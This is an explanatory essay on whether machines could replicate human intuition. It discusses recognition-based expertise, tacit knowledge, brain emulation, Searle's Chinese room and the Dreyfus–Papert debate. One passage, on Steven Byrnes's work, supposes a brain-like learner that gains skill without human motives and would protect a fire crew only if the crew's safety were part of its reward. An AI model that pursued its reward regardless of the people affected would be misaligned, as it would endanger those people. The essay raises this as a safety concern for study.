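# Human intuition in machines and claims about the limits of future AI

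## What intuition is and what is being claimed about machines

Intuition is fast judgement that people reach without conscious reasoning and often cannot explain. For example, a nurse may feel that a baby is ill before any test confirms it, or a chess master may see the right move at a glance. Some people expect engineers to reproduce intuition in machines once neuroscientists understand the brain, while others are sure that no machine will ever have it. They disagree partly because they use the word "intuition" for several different things.

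In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman retells a much-repeated example of intuition that he heard from his colleague Gary Klein. A team of firefighters entered a house where the kitchen was burning and began to hose it down. The commander heard himself shout at them to get out, without knowing why, and the floor collapsed almost as soon as they had left. He realised only afterwards that the fire had been unusually quiet and his ears unusually hot. The heart of the fire was in the basement beneath them. Longer versions add that the water had less effect on the flames than it should have, and that the commander had no reason to suspect the house had a basement.

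In December 2024 Marieke van Otterdijk, a robotics researcher, commented on this episode in the University of Oslo's *Humans have one characteristic that AI and robots are far from having*. She said robots can do nothing similar "for now" and that she did not know whether they ever will. Van Otterdijk wrote her doctorate on a theoretical framework for robotic intuition, and for part of it she observed how people respond to robots, for instance when one introduced itself and offered a handshake in a nursing home. Those studies examined human intuition around robots and did not test whether a robot could judge danger, so her remark, now nearly two years old, is a specialist's assessment of her field and not a measured result.

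*Firefighting robots must be developed responsibly* (Leiden University, 2025) summarises a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on how to design such robots. The commentary stresses that experienced fire crews "rely heavily on intuition".

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that intuition works through memory. Something in the situation serves as a cue, and the cue calls up stored information that contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. Kahneman and Klein endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They point out that it makes an expert having a hunch comparable to a small child recognising a dog, and neither can say how they know. Simon's evidence came largely from chess. He and William Chase estimated that a master can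 immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 stored patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes research on fire commanders for the US Army. The researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to compare just two options, but most came up with only one. Experience suggested a plausible plan, and the commander imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. He then used it, changed it, or dropped it for the next most plausible one. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. On his account, the plan comes to mind quickly, and a slower, more deliberate check follows when there is time.

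Outsiders can sometimes identify the cues behind this kind of recognition. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and created a training programme for new nurses.

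### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman had reasons to admire experts less than Klein did. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's figures showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain when he made them. When the two psychologists compared their views, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, where perceptible cues reliably indicate what will happen next, and a judge who has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

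Burning buildings usually give signs before they collapse, and an experienced commander has attended many fires, so there is good reason to trust his alarm. A trader's feeling about a single stock deserves much less trust, because any public cue to the stock's future would already have moved the price. An environment can be regular enough to learn from even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where good players learn to find the favourable bets. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and they kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

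The University of Oslo article cites Kahneman's book but wrongly says that the fire was in a New York skyscraper on September 11, 2001, and that the commander's ears were cold. The change of setting matters because Kahneman and Klein use a skyscraper fire as their example of firefighters who had no opportunity to learn the signs. The heat shielding of that building's supports had unexpected damage, so a correct hunch there would have been luck.

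People cannot tell by introspection whether their intuitive judgments come from luck or skill. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective sign that separates sound intuitions from bad ones, and they regard a person's confidence as poor evidence that the person is right. Judging whether an intuition is reliable requires examining the environment and the person's history in it. A similar test applies to software, since a machine also cannot learn from data that has no regularities.

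### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The commander's cues were tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, recall the example that opened his 1966 account. People can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. A witness can convey a face with a police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but only by comparing each drawing with a memory he could not have described unaided. "We can know more than we can tell," Polanyi wrote, and writers on automation now call the obstacle this poses to automation Polanyi's paradox.

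Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists at work, asks why people cannot tell, and his answer divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words with some effort, but have not. Collins studied how Western laboratories struggled for years to reproduce a measurement on sapphire that Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow had been making for two decades. The Western scientists began to doubt the Russian results, and trust returned only when scientists from the two sides made the measurements together. The nurses' cues are also relational tacit knowledge, since the nurses could describe them when questioned patiently.

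Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, though scientists who studied her nerves and muscles could in principle write down how she does it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. The usual example is the living rules of a language. Speakers follow and change them together, and nobody knows how to state them all. Collins thinks this is the kind of tacit knowledge that stands in the way of machines.

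### Three meanings and four strengths of claim

"Replicating intuition" can mean matching the performance, so that a machine judges or acts as well as a person with good intuition, by whatever means. In the house fire, this would have been easy in one respect, since a heat sensor in the basement would have got the men out. It can also mean copying the process, so that the machine reaches its judgement by the same steps as the human brain. How hard this is depends on how finely the steps are described. Software that compares a new case with stored ones already comes near to Simon's sequence of cue, memory and answer, but it is nowhere near a copy at the level of nerve cells. Finally, it can mean sharing the experience, so that the machine also has the felt hunch, such as the commander's sense that something was wrong.

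An old experiment by Lewis Goldberg shows that a formula can outperform an expert without thinking like one. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge, from the personality test profiles of 861 patients, who was psychotic and who was neurotic. For each clinician he fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the test's 11 scales, that imitated the clinician's verdicts. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to consistency, because a formula, unlike a clinician, always gives the same answer to the same profile. The result may not extend to every field. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do better than people where cues are weak, and also where cues are so dependable that people err only through lapses of attention. Firefighting, which they rate as fairly regular, seems to lie somewhere in between.

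Sources disagree on whether the feeling of a hunch contributes anything to the judgement. In the Association for Psychological Science's *What Was I Thinking?*, Kahneman describes the expert as hardly conscious of deciding. If confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, a machine without feelings might lose little by lacking them. Van Otterdijk gives emotion a larger role, saying that emotion and free association help make human decisions quick and adaptable.

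Claims about machines also differ in strength. A speaker may hold that machine intuition is possible in principle, that it will happen, that it will happen by a certain date, or that it never will. Only the claim with a date can be refuted by waiting and seeing no such machine, because "it will happen" has no deadline. An impossibility claim is a statement that machines, or machines of a given kind, will never do a certain thing. A single working machine would refute it, but no number of failures can prove it, so anyone who makes one needs to argue why the failures must continue. Machine intuition could also be possible in principle and still never happen, if it costs too much or governments forbid it.

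The table sorts van Otterdijk's statement along with three everyday remarks, which are typical wordings and not quotations.

| Statement | What "intuition" means in it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Van Otterdijk: robots can do nothing similar "for now" | Matching the performance | None of the four; it describes the present and leaves the future open |
| "Once we understand the brain, machines will have intuition" | Copying the process | Will happen, with no date |
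| "In ten years a robot will command a fire crew as well as a veteran" | Matching the performance | Will happen by a date |
| "A computer will never have a gut feeling" | Sharing the experience | Never |

The remark about gut feeling causes the most trouble. Taken literally, it is about experience, so no test of a machine's judgement can confirm or refute it. But people tend to use it to make a point about performance, for instance that a hospital should not leave diagnosis to software, and that point needs evidence about diagnoses. The remark about the brain also has a gap, because even if understanding the brain were enough to build a copy, a quite different machine might match its performance first.

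### Copying the brain or learning from examples

Engineers could try to build machine intuition by copying the brain. The most literal plan is whole brain emulation, a proposed computer model of one brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Engineers could instead largely ignore how the brain works and have software learn from examples of good judgement and their outcomes. The difference between this second approach and older software matters for nearly every claim about what computers cannot do.

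In a rule-based program, people write the knowledge down as explicit instructions. To build a collapse alarm this way, a programmer would ask commanders what they look for and turn their answers into rules such as "if the room is hotter than this and the fire is quieter than that, sound the alarm". The commander could not have supplied such a rule beforehand, because he did not know what had alarmed him until he thought about it afterwards.

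A learned model, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training, so no one has to state the rule. It consists mainly of a large set of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less arbitrary. For a collapse alarm, the engineers would collect records of many fires, including temperatures, sound levels, the effect of the water and whether the floor held. The model takes in the measurements from one fire and guesses whether the floor held. The training procedure compares the guess with what happened and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times across all the records, and the engineers then test the model on fires that they kept out of the training. Where no records exist, a program can sometimes learn by trial and error instead. It acts and receives a score, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to favour whatever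 led to higher scores.

The rule is also hard to work out afterwards. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial face recognition system in which one component turns each face into a list of numbers that no one can interpret, and a memory then matches that list against stored ones. Two of the four authors work for the company that sells the memory, which is a reason to discount their claims about it, but uninterpretable numbers like these are common in learned models. At least in performance, the system is close to Polanyi's example, because it picks out the right face and its builders cannot say which features it relied on.

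The University of Oslo article calls the decision-making of today's robots "quite rigid" and attributes this to algorithms that look for logical solutions. That description fits rule-based programs well but learned models much less, so how much "for now" matters depends largely on which kind of software a robot runs. Kahneman and Klein's conditions point to a different weakness in learned models, which is that they need examples. Detailed recordings of houses in which the floor later gave way are probably scarce. A model trained only on ordinary house fires would be no better prepared for a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding than the firefighters were.

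## The argument that understanding the brain will give machines intuition

The remark "once we understand the brain, machines will have intuition" is the short form of an argument with four steps.

1. Physical processes in the brain produce intuition.
2. People can come to understand those processes.
3. People can reproduce whatever they understand well enough.
4. So people can build machines that have intuition.

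The argument concludes only that such a machine is possible. It doesn't show when one will be built or that anyone will choose to build it, so it supports a weaker claim than the remark makes. It also works only if "intuition" keeps one meaning throughout. Someone who accepts that physical processes produce the fire commander's correct judgement, and then concludes that a machine could feel his alarm, has switched from intuition as judgement to intuition as feeling.

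### Simon's early version

Herbert Simon was making a similar argument by 1961. He and Allen Newell had helped write the General Problem Solver, a rule-based program that compared its current position with its goal and looked for a move that would reduce the difference. It could solve puzzles such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. To see whether people think in the same way, Newell and Simon compared the program's step-by-step record with that of a person working on a problem, and the two partly matched. As the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Simon concluded that rules of thumb are at the core of human problem solving. As researchers began to understand these rules, he wrote, "the mystery begins to dissolve" from intuition and judgement.

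In another paper Newell and Simon were more careful, calling their evidence fragmentary and the program a good first approximation to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. Dreyfus's bibliography dates the enthusiastic paper to February 1961 and the cautious one to April, though he tells the story as if the caution came first. By December 1962 Newell admitted that most of the basic problems in organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent.

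Simon was looking for steps that a person could report while working and a programmer could write down, not for an account of nerve cells. People cannot report the steps behind an intuitive judgement, so a partial match on puzzles was weak evidence about intuition. His later account of intuition as recognition relies much less on rules of thumb.

### Whether the brain is a machine

The best-supported of the three premises is that physical processes produce intuition. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that follow laws and interact in lawful ways. In Think:Act Magazine's *Taking the A out of AI* (2018), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson says he has little doubt that AI can eventually mimic the mind, because the mind is a physical system made of atoms.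 Brain injuries provide evidence about intuition in particular. After a stroke, some people can no longer recognise familiar faces, although they still see the eyes, nose and mouth.

Objections to this premise differ in how much they would rule out. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that human minds surpass any machine. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Lucas thought that a human mathematician could still see that such a statement was true. But the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and people have no such assurance about their own reasoning. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that such a brain would still be mechanical, and that engineers might build devices that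 use the same processes. If Penrose is right, ordinary computers cannot do what the brain does, but other machines still might.

Only a strong form of dualism would stop the argument here. It would have to hold that something nonphysical helps to produce behaviour and that nobody can emulate or artificially create it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he does not regard the question as entirely settled. This strong dualism also has little to do with intuition as Simon later defined it, since storing patterns and matching new cases to them does not seem to need anything nonphysical.

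### Whether people can understand it

In June 2013 the columnist David Brooks wrote in the *New York Times* that it was probably impossible to understand a person's emotions and hopes from a map of brain activity. The neuroscientist John Kubie replied the same day in *Will We Ever Understand the Mind?* (2013). He imagined a robot that behaves in the ways Brooks thought were beyond explanation, for instance by saying "I am angry" at suitable moments. An engineer given the robot without its plans might struggle to work out how it functioned, but Kubie thought it would be "foolish" for the engineer to declare that nobody could understand it in mechanical terms. He argued that neuroscientists were in the engineer's position, with evolution as the designer, and had only just started. He called it "intellectually flabby" to say so early that the job could not be done, and compared this to the nineteenth-century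 creationist argument that the eye was too perfect to have evolved.

One weakness of the comparison is that Kubie's robot is certain to be simple enough for a person to understand, because a person designed it, whereas the brain evolved and may not be. But Kubie calls himself agnostic about whether neuroscience will solve the problem of the mind, and says he does not know how to build free will or felt experience into a robot, or how to test for them. He argues only that present ignorance does not show that the task is impossible.

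Jonathan Whitlock, who leads a research group at the Kavli Institute for Systems Neuroscience, seems to hold the opposite view from Kubie. He told Think:Act Magazine that the more he learns about how complicated a rat's brain is, the more he thinks people will never be able to re-create one physically in hardware. In the same answer, he also said that the brain's computations are "by no means sacred" and that AI will almost certainly match or exceed them.

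The two men are mostly answering different questions. Kubie defends the possibility of understanding the brain, while Whitlock doubts that anyone can build a copy but expects machines to match the brain's performance anyway. They do disagree over the word "never". Whitlock's doubt comes from knowing more about the brain, so it is better evidence than a columnist's hunch, but it is evidence of how much work a copy would take, not that the work must always fail.

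### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers's own argument relies on whole brain emulation and does not assume that we will understand the brain. The emulation needs to match the original brain's behaviour only approximately.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulated brain would amount to AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

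Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate efforts to stop the work might prevent such a system from being built. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so the argument is about whether an emulation would match human performance, not what it would feel.

An emulation of the fire commander's brain would shout at the crew to get out, and its builders would not need to know why. They would need an accurate record of the parts of his brain and how each affects its neighbours. Chalmers supports the second premise by saying that people can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as they like, and that he sees no limit to progress in simulating biological machines. On the first point, however, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom note in *Whole Brain Emulation*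 (2008) that even if a computer can in principle compute everything a brain does, the computation may not be feasible.

### How much detail an emulation would need

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a May 2007 workshop in Oxford for neuroscientists, computing specialists and others. They distinguish knowing how the brain is organised, down to how each part responds to signals, from knowing why it is organised that way. Emulation mainly needs the first, and they think it entirely possible that scientists could acquire all of that knowledge without learning how the parts produce intelligence. But they say some understanding of function is unavoidable in practice, because researchers have to recognise which data matter and test whether the model works.

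How much data they need depends on how finely the model describes the brain. The roadmap lists eleven levels.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and the steps that process it, as in early rule-based programs |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population model | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
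| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of their connections |
| 5. Electrophysiology | As level 4, plus electrical currents and voltages in the cells |
| 6. Metabolome | As level 5, plus the concentrations of signalling and other chemicals |
| 7 to 9. Proteins | Protein levels and gene activity, then protein complexes, then their places in the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
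| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Simon's programs were attempts at level 1. The neural networks in learned models resemble level 3, although no one has fitted them to a particular brain. Models near the top of the table need little computing power, but the programmer has to know what each brain area computes. Models further down involve simpler physics but need enormous amounts of data and computation.

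In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. The participants agreed that levels 4 to 6 would require scanning the whole brain at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres wide. Neuroscientists are still a long way from a working human emulation. A group connected with Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, plans to publish an updated roadmap.

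Whole brain emulation assumes that at some level the finer detail stops mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict a laser beam without following every atom, but a turbulent fluid has no scale separation because tiny disturbances grow until they change the whole flow. Experimenters have found that stimulating a single neuron can influence a decision about a sensation, which shows that small events in the brain sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale separation.

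The roadmap also defines grades of success, which correspond roughly to the three meanings of replicating intuition. An emulation that could do all the tasks of a normal human job would match the performance. One that reproduced the activity of a particular person's brain would copy the process, keeping most of that person's memories and skills, including a commander's memory of past fires. One that had the same subjective states as the original would share the experience. Sandberg and Bostrom include this last grade for completeness but do not examine it, because they find it poorly understood and hard to test.

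### Searle's objection that simulating a thing does not produce it

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against the idea that a program could have a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book and passes back other shapes, which are answers a native speaker might give. The man understands none of it, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

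Some researchers replied that the program could instead simulate the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by imagining the man operating a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in that brain. The man follows instructions for turning the valves, and the right answers come out. Searle insists that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, just as a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down. The pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity, but in his view they lack the brain's causal powers, meaning its physical capacity to produce mental states.

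Searle says that people are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one could presumably think too. He objects to the idea that software alone could think, whatever hardware runs it.

Searle's objection does not dispute that a machine could match the performance, since he stipulates that the room's answers are correct. He also allows that a program could copy the brain's steps, but he denies that the steps bring understanding with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, understanding for Searle seems to involve conscious states, so of the three meanings, his objection is mainly about sharing the experience. A simulated fire does not burn a real house, but a warning from a simulated commander, played over a loudspeaker, could get a real crew out, because a simulation can supply the information a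 firefighter needs from a warning.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that an emulation could have experience as well. He agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but says a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts affect one another. To argue that the same is true of being conscious, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour would never change, and their experience would either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. Chalmers thinks it extremely unlikely that experience would vanish with the replacement of one neuron. If it faded, the person might lose all experience of colour, for example, while still insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to take seriously that anyone could be so wrong about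 their own mind. He concludes that experience would remain even after every neuron had been replaced.

A defender of Searle can accept the conclusion that Chalmers finds incredible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Zenon Pylyshyn's 1980 description of someone who receives chips in this way and keeps talking normally but eventually stops meaning anything by the words. Chalmers says that nobody has a "consciousness meter", so observers could not settle the matter even by doing the operation. His argument also assumes that an artificial part can reproduce a neuron's behaviour exactly.

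Searle's thought experiment also depends on a disputable judgement. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but it moves far too slowly for them to be visible. A reader's feeling that a man with a rule book could never produce understanding may be unreliable for a similar reason, since a brain takes far more steps than the man could in the same time.

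### Why understanding the brain might not be enough

The third step of the popular argument, that people can reproduce whatever they understand well enough, is false as a general rule. Astronomers know how the Sun shines, but no one can build another. Kubie says that biologists now know step by step how the eye evolved, but that knowledge is not a method for making one. Building a brain also requires knowing what to leave out, and an essay in The New Atlantis raises the question of which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation of the mind can omit. Someone could understand a good deal about memory and learning without being able to answer it.

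The step is true by definition if "well enough" means "well enough to build it". But the second step is then in doubt, because nobody has shown that people will come to understand the brain that well.

Even an exact model of the brain's learning method might not have intuition, because intuition also depends on what a person has lived through. A newborn has a human brain but lacks the experience to command a fire crew. The roadmap reflects this by distinguishing an emulation with the general learning capacity of the species from an emulation of one individual. The first kind would still need years of experience with fires, or a good substitute, before its hunches about them could be trusted.

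A machine may also need a body. According to Scientific American's *Electric Thoughts?*, the computer scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that a computer could grasp what its symbols mean only if it had senses that connected them with real objects. He proposes revising Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, to require that the machine also be in contact with the outside world. Turing wrote in 1948 that a machine should be free to "roam the countryside" and find things out for itself. Sandberg and Bostrom make the more limited assumption that an accurate emulation needs the brain and some parts of the body.

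Engineers might be able to give a machine the body and upbringing that intuition requires, since they can equip it with cameras, touch sensors and a place to practise. These requirements therefore do not show that machine intuition is impossible. But even with a complete science of the brain, engineers would still have to supply the experience.

### Why it might not be necessary

People often reproduce things before they understand them. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Engineers have also achieved the same results as nature by different means, as with aircraft, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

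Chalmers has a second argument that is more helpful here than his first. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight, so people should in principle be able to produce it faster. Chalmers accepts that a critic could resist this argument by replying that evolution needed an enormously complicated history, or extraordinary luck, which engineers could not repeat. Even so, evolution did produce intuition without a theory of it. Chalmers names emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning as possible routes to AI, and doubts only that programmers will succeed by writing in all the knowledge themselves.

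Learned models already follow one of these routes, and their designers took from the brain only the loose idea of linking many simple units together. Sometimes a learned model arrives at the brain's solution without being designed to copy it. Whitlock's favourite example is work from 1996 by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. They had a program learn to represent pictures of natural scenes with only a few units active at a time, and its units came to respond to images much as cells in the brain's primary visual area do. Whitlock compares this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar features.

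Brynjolfsson argues that the human mind is useful to engineers because it proves that a task is possible, but he advises against treating it as their only or even their main template, since machines with different strengths would complement people better. Neuroscience is therefore one source of ideas among several for engineers who want to match human performance. It matters more if they want to copy the process, because they would need to know a good deal about how the brain works, even if only one part at a time.

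### If people understood only part of the brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, divides understanding the brain into two achievements, where the argument so far has treated it as one. In his view, much of the brain, including the cortex, is a general learning system that acquires its knowledge during a person's life. A smaller, older part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives. It makes food rewarding and injury unpleasant, and provides the basis for social motives such as compassion and the desire for approval.

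Byrnes worries that researchers might work out the learning method before they work out the social drives. Engineers would then have reason to build the learner anyway and give it whatever rewards they chose, and it could acquire human-like skill, including intuition, without human-like motives. For example, a machine rewarded for putting out fires quickly might learn to sense a weak floor as well as any commander. It would use that knowledge to protect the crew only if its designers had made the crew's safety part of the reward, or if losing firefighters slowed the work. A human commander normally cares about his crew without anyone having to specify it.

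One reply is that skill and motive may be hard to separate. Whitlock says that mind and emotion evolved together, and that emotions may have developed out of the motivational states that drive behaviour in all animals. A child with no interest in faces or approval would probably learn little about people, so a learner without social drives might end up with poor social intuition. This reply is strongest for judgements about people. Whitlock notes that some mental work, such as algebra, does not depend on mood, and judging the state of a burning building may be closer to algebra in that respect. Designers can also give machines other incentives. Brynjolfsson observes that reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and punishments, already has something that might be called a primitive kind of emotion.

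A critic could also say that machines may pick up decent motives from examples of human conduct, without any innate drives. They may well learn to behave considerately in situations like those in the examples. But good conduct in ordinary cases cannot show whether they would still behave that way in unfamiliar situations, or when another reward favoured acting differently.

The order of discovery that Byrnes forecasts is also uncertain, since funders could change it by paying for more work on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Whole brain emulation would avoid the problem in a different way, because an accurate copy of a commander's brain would include his concern for his crew along with his skill, even if no one understood either.

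## Arguments that tacit judgement cannot be put into a machine

Someone can accept that physical processes in the brain produce intuition and still deny that programmers will ever get it into a computer. Dreyfus took this position in his 1965 paper criticising Simon's optimism. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published it when most AI researchers were writing rule-based programs. His claim concerned digital computers, which work through separate, exactly specified steps. He thought people reach many judgements in some other way, and that no list of such steps would do the same job.

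### What Dreyfus said programs leave out

Throughout the field, Dreyfus saw quick success on simple tasks followed by very little progress. For example, researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on automatic translation over the next ten years, but the programs still could not choose the right meaning of a word from its context. He traced failures like this to three abilities that people have and programs lacked.

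Dreyfus used the term fringe consciousness for people's awareness of things outside the centre of attention, such as a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. In his main example, a chess player thinking aloud remarks that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, then works out move by move how to take advantage of it. Programs could do the second step, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but he doubted that they could notice the undefended rook as the player did. Newell and Simon estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, which is too few to check every piece and its defenders in turn. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board stay at the edge of awareness and make one part of the board look promising.

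Simon's side could reply that the player searches unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if that search is fast and accurate, it doesn't continue until the best move comes to mind. If the search is poor, he saw no advantage in switching to a slow, conscious version of it. This objection is good against unconscious search but much weaker against Simon's later view that the master recognises a stored pattern, because recognising a pattern and calculating its consequences are different tasks.

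Dreyfus used work on logic puzzles to argue that programs depended on people to tell the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon compared a person transforming logical expressions with the General Problem Solver doing the same. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in the program corresponded to this. They had also described a program that planned its solutions by ignoring minor details. Before it ran, the programmers had divided the twelve permitted operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones, such as swapping the order of two terms. In Dreyfus's view, they had already done the part that took insight. Another program could make the division only if it had some way of telling what was essential, and he thought the same problem would arise for each further program.

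Dreyfus's third ability, ambiguity tolerance, concerns language. He took his example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who had become pessimistic about it. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English speaker knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could work this out, even with an encyclopedia, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that people settle a meaning only as far as the occasion requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and something else to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who might be a mile away. He argued that a computer would need the context to determine the meaning of any word, but could not determine the context until it had determined the meaning of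 every word.

He then sorted intelligent activity into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Associative: meaning and context do not matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Non-formal: depends on meaning and context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, everyday language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | None |
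| Simple formal: exact rules and manageable calculation | Nim, noughts and crosses, draughts | Good |
| Complex formal: exact rules but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, Go | Slight |

The fire commander's hunch belongs in the non-formal class, as does betting on horses, which Dreyfus used to explain why he thought the limit was permanent. A horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner occasionally decides a race. A program could never finish checking every possible factor, so it would have to leave some out and would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

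### The machine he did not rule out

Dreyfus allowed that a machine could have these abilities. He wrote that he had every reason to suppose the brain obeys physics and chemistry, so people ought to be able to build a device like it, perhaps with chemical solutions instead of switches. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate such a device by solving the equations that describe it. He dismissed this in practice because nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

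Dreyfus quoted with approval the engineer Claude Shannon's suggestion that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. Its parts would not carry out simple, easily described functions, and it would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. This fairly describes a learned model, except that learned models run on ordinary digital computers. Each step of the arithmetic is exact, but usually no single number inside the model stands for a fact such as "the rook is undefended". Dreyfus assumed that a digital machine must handle its subject matter in the same explicit form as its arithmetic, and that assumption has turned out to be false.

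He also pointed to evidence that nerve cells add up incoming signals by degrees and do not simply switch on and off. Turing (1950) had already considered this kind of objection. He compared a digital computer with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that used continuous quantities and gave slightly inexact answers. The computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. If asked for the value of pi, it might choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, picking 3.14 a little over half the time, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Turing's reply is enough for someone who wants to match a brain's performance, but it is of little help to someone who wants to copy the process.

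### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) went through these arguments one by one. He worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Dreyfus taught philosophy, and had arranged the game in which a chess program beat Dreyfus. His memo, a draft he marked as not for distribution, is often rude, but its criticisms of the reasoning are specific enough to check. It also covers matters such as whether a robot could play ping-pong.

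Papert's most important charge was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method exists. For example, Dreyfus argued that a computer could never use a huge store of facts because searching the list would take too long. Papert replied that this assumes the computer reads the list item by item. Nobody looks up a telephone number that way, because the directory is alphabetical, and programmers had several cleverer techniques. Papert used the term "unthinkable fallacy" for declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out.

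The supposed circle between words and context was another case. Papert offered two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. By Dreyfus's reasoning nobody could solve them, since x depends on y and y depends on x. But adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert argued that the circle does not make ambiguity in speech and text insoluble, because things that depend on each other can be worked out together. He still called ambiguity a serious practical problem and did not claim that language is as easy as the equations.

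Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the early failures showed that the tasks were too much for the computers of the day, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Dreyfus also overestimated computers when he explained the success of draughts programs by saying that a computer can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert put the average number of legal moves in draughts at about seven, which gives roughly 80 quadrillion sequences of twenty moves. No draughts program searched like that, so the difference between draughts and chess, on which much of Dreyfus's table depends, was one of degree.

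The horse-racing argument has a different fault. A program that ignores the jockey's quarrel will sometimes lose to a person who happens to know about it, but people miss such things too. Papert thought Dreyfus had proved only that machines cannot have a superhuman intelligence that overlooks nothing, while leading readers to believe he had proved something about ordinary intelligence. The house fire supports Papert here, since the commander did not know there was a fire in the basement. He was still right, because a few of the available cues were enough.

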